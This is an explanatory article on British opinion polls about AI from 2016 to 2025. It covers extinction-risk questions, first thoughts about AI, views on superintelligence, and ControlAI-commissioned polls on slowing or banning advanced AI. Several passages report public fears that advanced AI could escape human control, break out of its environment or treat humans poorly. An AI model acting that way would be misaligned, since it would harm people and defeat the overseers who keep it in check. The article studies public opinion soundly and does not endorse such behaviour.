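# YouGov polling on whether Britons fear AI causing human extinction

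## How many Britons named AI as a likely cause of human extinction?

Since 2016 the polling company YouGov has asked British adults several times which threats are most likely to cause human extinction, with artificial intelligence (AI) among the options. The share who chose AI rose from 5% in September 2016 to 17% in June 2023. Broadly, people who take the danger seriously fear that AI systems more capable than humans could escape human control, or could help someone build a weapon that kills vast numbers of people.

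YouGov is a British company that polls online, drawing its samples from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys in return for points. It counts more than 30 million registered members worldwide. Because these volunteers are not a cross-section of the country, YouGov weights its samples, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, region and similar traits. In a January 2022 survey on extinction, for example, it counted the 162 respondents aged 18 to 24 as 190 and the 482 aged 65 or over as 407 (YouGov, 2022).

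On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the government was looking at the matter very carefully. His government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at the summit acknowledging that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

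### The question and its waves

YouGov asks the extinction question on its own behalf rather than for a paying client. It asks respondents, "And which of the following, if any, do you think are the most likely ..." They can select up to three answers.

In January 2022, 7% of Britons chose robots or artificial intelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. The other options were nuclear war (43%), global warming or climate change (42%), a pandemic (30%), a meteor or asteroid (25%), an extreme seismic event such as a volcano or tsunami (23%), the bees dying out (16%), a solar flare (7%), a religious apocalypse (5%) and an alien invasion (2%). Three percent chose "other" and 14% said they did not know. Because robots and AI were a single option, respondents thinking of killer machines from films would have chosen the same answer as those thinking of software that its makers can't control.

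The list of possible causes has changed slightly over the years. In 2016, 2% of people chose a zombie outbreak, according to Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse*. That option was missing from the January 2022 table but was back by 2023. Because so few people chose it, its absence is unlikely to have affected the other results much.

Most of the sample sizes come from Clive Field, a historian who catalogues British surveys about religion and included these because they touch on religious apocalypse. Field's *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* records 1,581 adults for the 2016 wave. Field's 2023 and 2025 entries record 2,076 and 2,225. All the respondents lived in Great Britain, so the samples exclude Northern Ireland.

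YouGov asked this question twice in early 2022, first in January and again shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, publishing the second results on 10 March. AI stood at 7% both times. YouGov (2023) reported that AI had risen from 7% "as recently as February 2022" and that no other threat had gained since. That comparison must have been with the second poll, because nuclear war stood higher in 2023 than in January 2022.

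| Fieldwork | Adults | Robots/AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 September 2016 | 1,581 | 5% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| 21–23 January 2022 | 1,747 | 7% | 43% | 42% | 30% |
| Early 2022, after the invasion | – | 7% | 61% | 41% | – |
| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 2,076 | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| 20–21 January 2025 | 2,225 | – | about two thirds | – | – |

A dash means that the accounts of that wave give no figure. The most important missing figure is AI's share in January 2025. *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, Shawcroft's account of that wave for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, focuses on the nuclear result and gives no number for AI. The published trend for AI therefore effectively stops at 17% in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit, so we can't tell from it whether the summit,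 or the three years of AI progress since, changed anyone's mind.

Even at 17%, AI was a long way behind the leaders. It had less than a third of nuclear war's share and less than half of climate change's. (The same YouGov article contains a second, unrelated 17%: the share of Britons whose first thought about AI concerned its apocalyptic potential.)

In January 2022, before the rise, 10% of people aged 18 to 24 chose AI, as did 6% of those aged 25 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. These differences are too small to mean much, given how few young people were polled. Conservative voters chose AI somewhat more often than Labour voters, by 10% to 6%.

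### How solid is the rise from 7% to 17%?

Polls bounce around by chance, so it is worth doing the sum. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For 7% of 1,747 people (the January 2022 sample, since YouGov's article on the post-invasion wave gives no sample size) the margin is 1.2 points. For 17% of 2,076 people it is 1.6 points. For the difference between them, the two squared standard errors add up:

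1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,747 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 2,076) ≈ 0.020

The rise is therefore 10 points, give or take 2. YouGov rounds to whole percentages, which could add or remove up to another point. Even at the low end, the rise is far too big to be sampling luck. The same calculation for the earlier move from 5% to 7% gives a rise of 2 points, give or take 1.6, and rounding alone could account for most of that. AI's share probably hardly moved for more than five years and then more than doubled in about fifteen months.

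However, the formula assumes that every adult had the same known chance of being sampled, and with an opt-in panel nobody knows those chances. Weighting also makes a sample less precise than its size suggests, because a few heavily weighted people can swing the result. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 American adults, reports a margin of 2.6 points, where the textbook formula gives 2.2. If the British samples lose precision at the same rate, the margin on the ten-point rise grows from 2.0 to about 2.4 points, which is still far smaller than the rise itself.

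The margin of error doesn't cover the possibility that the panel differs from the public in ways that weighting misses. Verian (2026), a rival research firm, restricts one of its panels to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master list, and says that this costs more but ordinarily gives better data than a panel anyone can join. Opt-in panels can produce seriously flawed data. YouGov did the 2024 survey behind a Bible Society report on a "quiet revival" in the British church, and NatCen's *No revival in sight* says the survey has since been withdrawn. According to Acts Social, YouGov had found respondents in the sample whom it could now identify as fraudulent.

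Something like that probably doesn't explain AI's rise from 7% to 17%. A steady bias, such as a panel always a bit keener on technology than the country at large, would push up both figures and largely drop out of the difference between them. People clicking at random would choose an alien invasion about as often as AI, and only 2% chose aliens in January 2022. Aliens didn't gain by 2023 either, if AI was the only threat that did. Random clicking could therefore account for perhaps a couple of points of AI's share, but not ten. The 17% itself is more doubtful than the rise, because a steady bias would still affect each individual figure.

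### What picking up to three measures

The 17% includes everyone who ticked AI, however likely they think extinction is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years counts the same as someone who expects humanity to last a million years but, if pressed, finds AI a more plausible end than a solar flare.

AI's share also depends on what else is on the list, because respondents can pick only three threats. Someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous, but that nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are more dangerous, has no pick left for AI. The limit matters less than it might seem, because many people do not use all three picks and could add a threat without dropping another. In the January 2022 table, the shares add up to 203% and 86% of respondents named something, so those who answered made an average of about 2.4 picks.

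Within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the share of Britons naming nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 43% to 61%. YouGov found every other cause effectively unchanged, with climate change falling by one point. Many people seem to have added nuclear war to the causes they would have named in January. The risk of nuclear war had arguably grown in the meantime, so the rise was not only a response to headlines, but it shows how quickly answers can change with events.

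AI's ten-point rise in 2023 looks different. Over the same period, nuclear war fell from 61% to 55% and climate change from 41% to 38%. Some of AI's rise may therefore come from people who switched from nuclear war to AI as the war in Ukraine became familiar, and some from people who added AI to their other choices. Separating the two would require individual answers, not just percentages for the whole sample.

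YouGov began polling on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, when news coverage was linking AI to extinction in much the same words as the poll. YouGov said it was "no surprise" that concern had risen in such a week. But ChatGPT had also come out the previous November, and millions of people had tried it over the winter. YouGov ran no wave between early 2022 and that week, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from a year of watching AI improve and how much from two days of alarming coverage.

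The second kind does not necessarily fade. The share of Britons naming nuclear war kept most of its gain, standing at 55% fifteen months after the invasion and at about two thirds in January 2025, though the war was still going on.

### Contingency plans

In the same surveys, YouGov asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. Respondents could say yes to every threat on the list, and far more chose AI than when asked about likely causes of extinction. In 2016, 27% wanted plans for robots and AI. The share was 43% in January 2022, 44% in the wave after the invasion, and 64% in 2023.

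From January 2022 to June 2023, support for a plan rose much more for AI than for other threats. It rose by 21 points for AI, compared with 9 points for nuclear threats (to 88%), 5 for meteorites (to 62%), 3 for earthquakes and similar disasters (to 64%), 3 for pandemics (to 87%) and 1 for climate change (to 82%). Nearly all of the nuclear increase came straight after the invasion. By June 2023, AI had caught up with meteorites and earthquakes but was still more than 20 points below nuclear threats.

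Support for preparing for AI also rose earlier than the share of Britons naming it as a likely cause of extinction. Between 2016 and January 2022, support grew by 16 points, which YouGov called the biggest single change in the survey, while the share naming AI among their top three likely causes rose only from 5% to 7%.

However, people may want the government to plan for a threat without thinking it a likely cause of extinction. In January 2022, 15% of people wanted the government to prepare for an alien invasion and 20% for a religious apocalypse. 72% wanted a plan for the bees dying out, though only 16% thought it among the most likely causes of extinction. A person might want a plan for "robots / artificial intelligence" with job losses or cyberattacks in mind. The 64% is therefore good evidence that most Britons wanted the government to take threats from AI seriously, but weak evidence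 that they thought AI was likely to cause extinction.

### Extinction in one's own lifetime

The surveys also asked how likely human extinction was from any cause. In January 2022, 9% of Britons thought it very likely (2%) or somewhat likely (7%) in their lifetime, while 79% thought it unlikely, most of them "very unlikely". The share who thought extinction likely had barely changed by June 2023 (YouGov put it at 9–11% across the two years), even though more than twice as many people chose AI as a likely cause.

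In the January 2022 poll, many respondents named causes of human extinction while thinking it unlikely in their lifetime. Since 86% named at least one cause and 79% thought extinction unlikely in their lifetime, at least 65% must have done both. When asked how long humanity would last, 23% said it would never die out, so at least 9% of the sample must have said this and still named a cause.

At least a third of the 17% who chose AI did not think an extinction event likely in their lifetime. At most 11% of Britons in 2023 thought one likely, so even if all of them had chosen AI, the other 6 points would have come from people who did not. The true proportion is surely much higher, because those who expected extinction had nuclear war and climate change to choose from as well. If they chose AI at the same rate as everyone else, only about 2% of the public both chose AI and expected an extinction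 event in their lifetime.

Other wordings give quite different numbers. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) estimated that 9% of Britons would mention AI if asked to name causes of extinction without a list. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

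## What did Britons think of first when they thought about AI?

Fewer than one in five Britons in 2023 thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up. In May, 17% did, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society. YouGov asked again in the autumn, before the Bletchley summit, and the figures were 18% and 50%.

This question asks only what people think of first when they think about AI. Unlike the extinction question, in which 17% picked AI, it doesn't list rival threats or ask how likely or how bad anything is. YouGov's articles on the two rounds paraphrase the question and don't give sample sizes or fieldwork dates. The autumn article, *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, can be dated to 30 October 2023 because it mentions a warning that the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, had issued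 "today". Everyone had therefore answered before the summit opened on 1 November.

About a third of respondents gave neither answer. Some presumably didn't know, and others may have thought of both at once or of something else, such as a chatbot. The "everyday" answer also covers hopes as well as fears. A nurse who hopes AI will do the paperwork and an illustrator who expects to lose commissions to it are both thinking about jobs.

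### Mood, trust and understanding

In the autumn survey, 16% of Britons were optimistic about AI's impact, 35% were neutral and 35% were pessimistic. Only 18% thought the companies developing AI would do so responsibly, and 14% were confident that UK governments could regulate it effectively. Party made little difference to confidence in regulation (17% of Conservative voters, 13% of Labour voters). Among the optimists, 50% trusted the companies and 45% did not, but 58% lacked confidence in the government.

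Few people rated their own knowledge of AI highly. Seven percent said they had a "great deal" of understanding of what AI is, and 6% said the same of the issues around it. Around four in ten claimed a fair understanding, and about half said they had little or none. Among 18 to 24-year-olds, 55–63% claimed at least a fair understanding, compared with 34–36% of over-65s. When the pollster Savanta surveyed 2,060 people for PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit But Thinks Big Tech Has Too Much*, 65% said they knew what AI was but would not feel confident explaining it, and 26% felt they could explain it.

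YouGov (2023) also asked 2,805 adults, in a one-off daily question on 26 October, how much confidence they had "in the ability of current and future UK governments to effectively regulate" AI. In total, 13% chose one of the two confident answers (2% and 11%). The figure in the longer survey was 14%, but rounding alone could explain the difference (2.4% and 11.4% round down separately but add up to 13.8%). Even so, the daily question was probably separate fieldwork. YouGov published another question that day about whether workplaces should make staff declare romances with colleagues, which suggests that the daily questions covered unrelated topics and weren't part of a survey on AI. The 2,805 shouldn't be taken as the sample size for the first-thought question.

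Other pollsters mostly found the same lean towards pessimism in 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked whether AI brought more benefits or more risks. For *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, asked people to score AI's impact on society from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 4 to 7 as neutral.

| Survey | Timing in 2023 | Positive | Neutral or equal | Negative |
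|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | July to October | 14% | 43% | 28% |
| CDEI | August | 14% | 58% | 25% |
| YouGov | Published 30 October | 16% | 35% | 35% |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome | Published in summit week | 39% | – | 24% |

Savanta's poll is the exception. It asked about the impact on the UK's "society and economy", and the mention of the economy may have made respondents think of productivity. Its respondents also trusted the government more, with 38% trusting it to develop policies against AI's risks, though 51% did not. The level of pessimism therefore depends a good deal on who asks and how, but the distrust varies less. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of surveys from 2014 to 2023, reports that the public in Britain and America broadly supports regulating AI but trusts neither companies nor governments to do it well on their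 own.

### Why the answers hardly moved from May to October

YouGov reported that attitudes on every question in the survey had stayed constant since May. The publicity in that period made little difference, even though it included the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Sunak's response to it and months of build-up to a summit about the most advanced AI.

Part of the explanation is that the autumn survey ended before the summit began. The build-up could have influenced respondents, but the two days of evening news coverage featuring politicians and Elon Musk could not.

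The idea of dangerous AI was also familiar by May, when ChatGPT had been out for six months. In March, 29% of 2,000 UK adults polled by the research company Public First had called an AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation an important risk. In August, the CDEI's researchers found that the public widely recognised AI's existential risks. The UK Government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the full report of the CDEI survey, attributes this to media coverage. People can recognise a danger from the news without thinking of it first when they think about AI.

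Many people were also barely following the subject. Someone who knows little about AI but has a job is likely to think about the job, even if scientists have just signed a warning about AI.

YouGov could have missed a small change. If it polled about 2,000 people each time, as it usually does, the difference between 17% and 18% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, so survival's share could have risen by three points or fallen by one. A jump as large as the ten points in the extinction question would have been clear. Totals can also stay steady while people change their minds in both directions, which YouGov could have detected only by tracking the same people.

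The May figure helps a little in judging how much of that ten-point jump was due to the Center for AI Safety's statement. YouGov almost certainly asked the first-thought question before the statement came out on 30 May, and 17% of people already thought first of survival. If so, the statement didn't give them the idea, which makes it more plausible that some of the rise on the extinction question also came earlier in the year. But YouGov has no first-thought figure from 2022 to compare with, and alarm could have risen in June and faded by October.

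### Everyday harms first?

YouGov reported the 50% who thought first of everyday life alongside the TUC's warning that Sunak should not lose sight of "here and now" threats to jobs. The TUC gave the warning in an open letter that it coordinated with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed the letter, including Amnesty International, Mozilla, and union federations from Europe and America. The signatories complained that the summit was a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'", in the TUC's words, of systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They listed harms that people already suffered, such as being fired by an algorithm or profiled by a lender based on their identity or postcode. They also mentioned police using discredited software to predict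 crime, and big technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and much of their anger was about who had been left out of the summit. The TUC's Kate Bell said working people had yet to be given a say. Mary Towers, who led the TUC's work on AI in the workplace, told the Royal Academy of Engineering that for the unions, defining frontier AI was "quite a distant and technical question". The Institute for the Future of Work noted in *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) that work was not on the summit's formal agenda. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, did raise it in a speech that week.

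On the face of it, the poll backs the TUC. Britons were nearly three times as likely to think first of everyday life as of survival, and the worry about work has lasted. In May 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a King's College London survey in which seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. A government that wants to address voters' concerns could reasonably start with jobs.

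Frontier-risk advocates, who want policy to prioritize catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, can reply that people's first thoughts show what is on their minds, not how serious they think a risk is or what they want done about it. Few people will mention fatal crashes when asked what they first think of about driving, but they still want seat belts.

Some of the other 2023 results support this reply. When the CDEI asked what risks AI posed to society, 45% chose people losing their jobs and 34% chose humans losing control of AI. Respondents could choose more than one risk (the three most popular add up to 114%), and with that option, the share who chose loss of control was nearly twice the share who put survival first in YouGov's survey. Jobs still came top, but by a much smaller margin. Losing control of AI need not mean extinction, so the two answers are not quite the same. The policies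 people wanted differed even more from what they thought of first. In June, 64% wanted the government to have contingency plans for AI. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 60% wanted policy to prevent superintelligent AI in a YouGov poll the campaign group commissioned in October.

The reply is right about what the question measures, but the answers still have some value. People seldom vote on issues they seldom think about, so a minister reading these figures could reasonably conclude that neglecting jobs would lose more support than neglecting extinction. The figures don't show which danger is greater. A worker sacked by faulty software has been wronged even if nobody else in the country has thought about it, and if AI could kill everyone, that would still be true even if people were more worried about their jobs.

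Perhaps that is why hardly anyone seems to have used the first-thought figures in the 2023 debate. YouGov itself drew the link to the TUC, which cited no poll in its letter or press release. ControlAI and PoliticsHome had their own polls, as did the government, for which Deltapoll surveyed nine countries before the summit. CDEI's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* led with the widespread support it found for safety testing. Even YouGov had put the May figures in the last paragraph of its June article, whose headline was about the rise in the number of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

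### Human-level AI and superintelligence

From 1 to 4 December 2023, a month after the summit, YouGov surveyed 2,082 adults in Great Britain, partly about "artificial general intelligence", meaning hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. Of those surveyed, 43% thought its arrival would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Among over-55s, the figures were 48% and 24%.

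In the poll, 50% of Britons thought AI would be good for businesses, but 57% thought it would be bad for workers. People were also less comfortable with more intelligent AI. For an AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% uncomfortable. The figures were 37% and 50% for an AI of human-level intelligence, and 26% and 60% for one more intelligent than the average person.

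In the same survey, YouGov asked how a superintelligence, more capable than the smartest humans, would treat people. Of the respondents, 42% said poorly and 15% said well, while the other 43% gave another answer or did not know. YouGov suggested that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films might have influenced the result. Another question in the survey might also have influenced it. That question asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human, and 50% said poorly. Respondents who saw it first might already have been thinking about mistreatment, and perhaps about revenge.

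YouGov found that 42% of Britons expected a superintelligence to treat humans badly, but only 18% thought of survival first when they thought about AI. If December's respondents were like October's, at least 24% of Britons expected bad treatment without having survival as their first thought, even if everyone who thought first of survival was also in the 42%.

These answers are consistent. In 2023, "AI" mostly meant ChatGPT and image generators, so people naturally thought of what those tools might do to their work. The December questions asked them to imagine something far more powerful. They could expect such a machine to behave badly and also expect it never to exist, or not for a century. Poor treatment also includes many things less severe than extinction, such as being bossed about, spied on or ignored.

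The 43% who expected human-level AI to make society worse are even easier to explain. Many of them were probably thinking about jobs, given that 57% expected it to be bad for workers and given the answers to the first-thought question. People can think first of everyday life and still be quite pessimistic about AI.

Some of these answers were probably also loosely held. About half the public had told YouGov weeks earlier that they understood little or nothing about AI, and YouGov was now asking them to predict how a superintelligence would behave. Someone who worried about work and had never considered the question could still guess "poorly" in a few seconds.

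## Did Britons want AI slowed, paused or banned?

In October 2023, 57% of UK adults told YouGov that they supported slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, while 24% opposed it. In the same survey, 60% supported an international treaty banning AI smarter than humans. The campaign group ControlAI paid for the survey and chose its topics, while YouGov did the fieldwork. YouGov doesn't appear to have asked Britons in 2023 whether AI development should pause, though it asked Americans several times.

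### What ControlAI wanted

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a non-profit that started in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the group's first target as "responsible scaling policies", which are voluntary promises by AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities as they build larger ones. ControlAI objected that the companies wrote the rules themselves, could break them if a competitor seemed reckless, and could keep building until a test found something dangerous.

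In *Taking control*, the campaigners Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. A single multinational laboratory would be exempt. Companies working below the cap but above a lower threshold would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. Miotti and Wasil hoped most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit.

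They wrote that these proposals had strong support among the British and American public, which overstates the British results. Most Britons supported a global watchdog for AI, but that is quite different from a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced systems. ControlAI's summary of the poll also mentions no question about a cap near the size of ChatGPT.

### The October 2023 results

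YouGov surveyed 2,086 UK adults online on 18 and 19 October, according to ControlAI's *Poll Results*. ControlAI published its summary on 25 October, a week before the summit. The summary paraphrases most of the questions and is loosely written (it dates the 2016 EU referendum to 2017), so it is an unreliable guide to the exact wording.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban non-consensual deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
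| Hold tech companies liable for harms | 79% | – |
| Set up a global watchdog | 78% | 8% |
| Prevent AI from rapidly gaining superhuman abilities | 74% | – |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
| Regulate the creation of AI models | 71% | 9% |
| Limit AI models that we don't understand | 69% | 11% |
| Ban smarter-than-human AI by treaty | 60% | – |
| Slow the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

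A dash means that the summary gives no figure.

The most popular proposal dealt with deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, which were already harming people. This fits the answers to YouGov's first-thought question, in which everyday effects came well ahead of survival. ControlAI went on to campaign against deepfakes until June 2024. It argued that stopping them meant regulating the most advanced AI models, and that this would also reduce the risk to humanity. But wanting fake pornography banned doesn't imply wanting limits on the largest models. Miotti and Wasil themselves say that the vast majority of AI development would fall far below their cap. That probably includes many of the tools that make deepfakes.

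Slowing AI down had the least support and by far the most reported opposition. Slightly fewer people wanted AI slowed than wanted smarter-than-human AI banned, even though a ban sounds more drastic. This may be because a slowdown could hold back tools that people already use, or hope their doctor will use, whereas the ban covered something nobody had built.

Every proposal in ControlAI's summary won a majority, which is a reason for some caution. People tend to agree with survey statements, and pollsters can check for this by including statements that point the other way. The summary reports no item in which agreeing meant wanting less regulation. This tendency can't fully explain the results, because support ranged from 57% to 86%, but it could have raised all the figures by a few points.

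ControlAI was impressed that so few people answered "don't know" to technical questions. Only 18% did when asked whether companies should register large training runs, the long stretches of computing that produce a new model. But many Britons said they understood little about AI, so many probably supported registration because registering something dangerous sounds sensible, whether or not they knew what a training run was.

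### Was the support cross-party?

ControlAI said opinion on AI policy was "not polarised along party political lines", and the published breakdowns mostly support this. More than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters wanted policy to prevent AI from rapidly gaining superhuman abilities, as did more than 70% of both Remain and Leave voters. Majorities of every party's voters supported the treaty. The largest party gap in the summary is 10 points, with 73% of Labour voters and 63% of Conservatives saying AI is an important issue for public policy.

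The second claim was that neither major party would risk alienating "a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. This is plausible for a watchdog, which only 8% of the public opposed. It is less plausible for slowing AI down, which 24% opposed, because that is a lot of voters whichever party they support. ControlAI's summary gives no party figures for that question.

People who voted Leave in the EU referendum were more likely than Remain voters to support an international treaty against smarter-than-human AI (69% to 60%). If about 800 respondents had voted each way, the margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 5 points, so the difference is probably real. Age may explain it, since Leave voters are older on average and older people were more pessimistic about human-level AI in YouGov's December survey.

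Support for the treaty must also have been below 60% among people who hadn't voted in the referendum, because the overall figure of 60% is an average across that group, Remain voters (60%) and Leave voters (69%). If non-voters made up a quarter of the sample and the rest split evenly between Remain and Leave, their support would have been about 47%. This group includes people who stayed at home in 2016 and people who were too young to vote, and many of them may have answered "don't know" rather than opposed the treaty.

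### How campaigners retold the figures

ControlAI wrote in its summary that 74% of voters wanted to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Other accounts soon omitted the word "rapidly". Miotti and Wasil wrote that 74% believed the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". The Campaign for AI Safety (2023), which was paying for London billboards calling for a pause, told its supporters that 74% believed preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities was "crucial".

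*Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, kept the reference to speed. However, it reported the 60% support for a treaty as "over 60%" and credited the poll to YouGov without mentioning that ControlAI had paid for it.

Dropping "rapidly" changes the meaning, because someone happy for superhuman AI to arrive gradually over fifty years could agree with ControlAI's version and reject the other two. Since 74% wanted to prevent a rapid arrival and 60% wanted a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI, at least 14% of adults must have supported the first but not the second. Some of them may have disliked treaties rather than bans. The gap was bigger among American voters asked two very similar questions. According to PauseAI, 70% supported preventing AI from "quickly" reaching superhuman capabilities, but only 49% supported an international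 treaty to ban it.

Miotti and Wasil also mixed British and American results. Their opening summary lists five figures as "recent YouGov polling", including 82% who preferred to slow AI development. Their appendix shows that the 82% is American. The British figure from ControlAI's own poll was 25 points lower, so anyone who read only the summary could easily have got the wrong number for Britain.

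In its summary, ControlAI pointed readers to a story about the poll on the *i* newspaper's website. ControlAI later said its wider campaign had made AI front-page news and kept an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's communiqué, but it did not say what part the poll had played.

Supporting a ban in a survey also takes much less effort than campaigning for one. In the same newsletter that reported the poll, the Campaign for AI Safety promoted a petition for a worldwide moratorium on AI development, which had 48 signatures. Most of the public had surely never heard of the petition, so the count is a poor measure of how many people would have liked a moratorium. But it suggests that the 60% had not yet formed a movement.

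### What wording can do

The best evidence on how question wording affects answers comes from American polls about a pause. In early April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support one. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those asked, 69% supported a pause and 13% opposed it.

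YouGov ran an experiment from 7 to 11 April to test whether the wording had pushed people towards yes. It randomly gave each of 1,000 American citizens one of three versions.

| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Original, with the technology leaders' fears | 61% | 19% |
| The leaders' fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

(Some later accounts give 58% for the first version, probably because of rounding.)

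YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, which is a fair description of the results, but the experiment was too small to show much. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the 4-point difference between the first two is about 7.5 points, so mentioning the leaders' fears could have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it slightly. All respondents had also just answered questions about AI and other threats ending the human race, so they had already been prompted to consider that risk before the pause question.

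The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, about a week later. This drop is larger than any difference between the three versions, and probably too large to be chance. Possible reasons are that the letter was fresher news during the first poll and that the two polls asked different questions beforehand.

Rethink Priorities, a research group, put a more neutral version of the question to 2,444 American adults later that month. The new version referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. The group estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause, 25% would oppose it and 20% were neutral. It suggested that its wording might explain the lower support. It had also recruited people from a different online pool and used a different statistical method, so the wording may not be the only reason.

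Changing what people can choose between seems to matter more than adding or removing an argument. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution about AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that its compilers kept updating until 2024, gives several results from that one survey:

- 82% wanted to "go slowly and deliberately", against 8% who wanted to speed up.
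- 72% wanted to slow AI's development and deployment, against 12% who wanted it to go faster.
- 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 26% disagreed.
- 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, and 25% opposed it.

A campaigner could truthfully report 82% and a sceptic 49% from the same respondents. In March, Public First had offered Americans a middle option, and only 33% chose to slow AI down, while 39% wanted it to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted it to accelerate. Just 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and twice as many thought it was a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most Americans supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

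ControlAI reported only support and opposition for its British slowdown question, with no middle option. If respondents could have chosen "about the same pace", some of the 57% who supported a slowdown would probably have done so, and support might well have fallen below half. How far it would have fallen is unknown, since Britons may differ from Americans. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, so more Britons probably wanted AI to slow down than to speed up.

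In YouGov's own December 2023 survey, 60% of Britons were uncomfortable with AI more intelligent than the average person, which gives some support to the treaty result. ControlAI's figure was also 60%, but the match is a coincidence, because discomfort with something is much weaker than wanting a treaty against it. Still, YouGov's finding makes it less likely that ControlAI created the unease through its choice of questions.

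### The January 2025 poll

ControlAI commissioned another YouGov poll fifteen months later. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% of 2,344 UK adults, surveyed on 16 and 17 January, supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. It also reports that 73% wanted to halt the "quick development" of superintelligence, so speed was still part of that question.

The two figures had been 60% and 74% in 2023. The first figure is not fully comparable with the later one, because the earlier question was about an international treaty and the later one was about a prohibition. The margin of error on the change is about 3 points. Still, there is no sign that more than a year of improvements in AI had made Britons more supportive of a ban, or that growing familiarity with AI had made them less supportive.

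Respondents were keener on rules against particular dangers. In the 2025 poll, 75% wanted to prohibit AI that could break out of its environment and 63% wanted to prohibit AI that could improve itself. The most popular measure, at 87%, was requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Fewer people wanted to ban AI that is "smarter than human", perhaps because that could describe a good AI doctor, while AI that "breaks out" sounds dangerous.

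Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reported the poll for TIME magazine on 6 February, shortly before world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI. Perrigo noted that ControlAI had commissioned the poll, and contrasted the results with the actions of the Labour government, which had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election but repeatedly delayed its bill. Perrigo wrote that the results reflected "growing public anxieties", but ControlAI's two polls show that support for restrictions was strong, not that it was growing.

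ControlAI released the poll alongside a statement from 16 parliamentarians from both major parties, who warned that superintelligent AI would "compromise national and global security" and called on the government to introduce the binding regulation it had promised for the most powerful systems. This was milder than the ban 60% of respondents had supported, since regulation need not mean a ban. Miotti told TIME that nobody should pursue superintelligence "until we know how to prove that they're safe". The published results don't show how many of the 60% would have agreed with that condition and how many wanted a permanent ban.

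Many respondents may not have known that anyone was trying to build superintelligence. In a 2024 Public First survey, 40% of UK adults were unaware that leading AI laboratories were aiming for it, and only 21% thought trying to create it was a good idea.

### Would a ban achieve anything?

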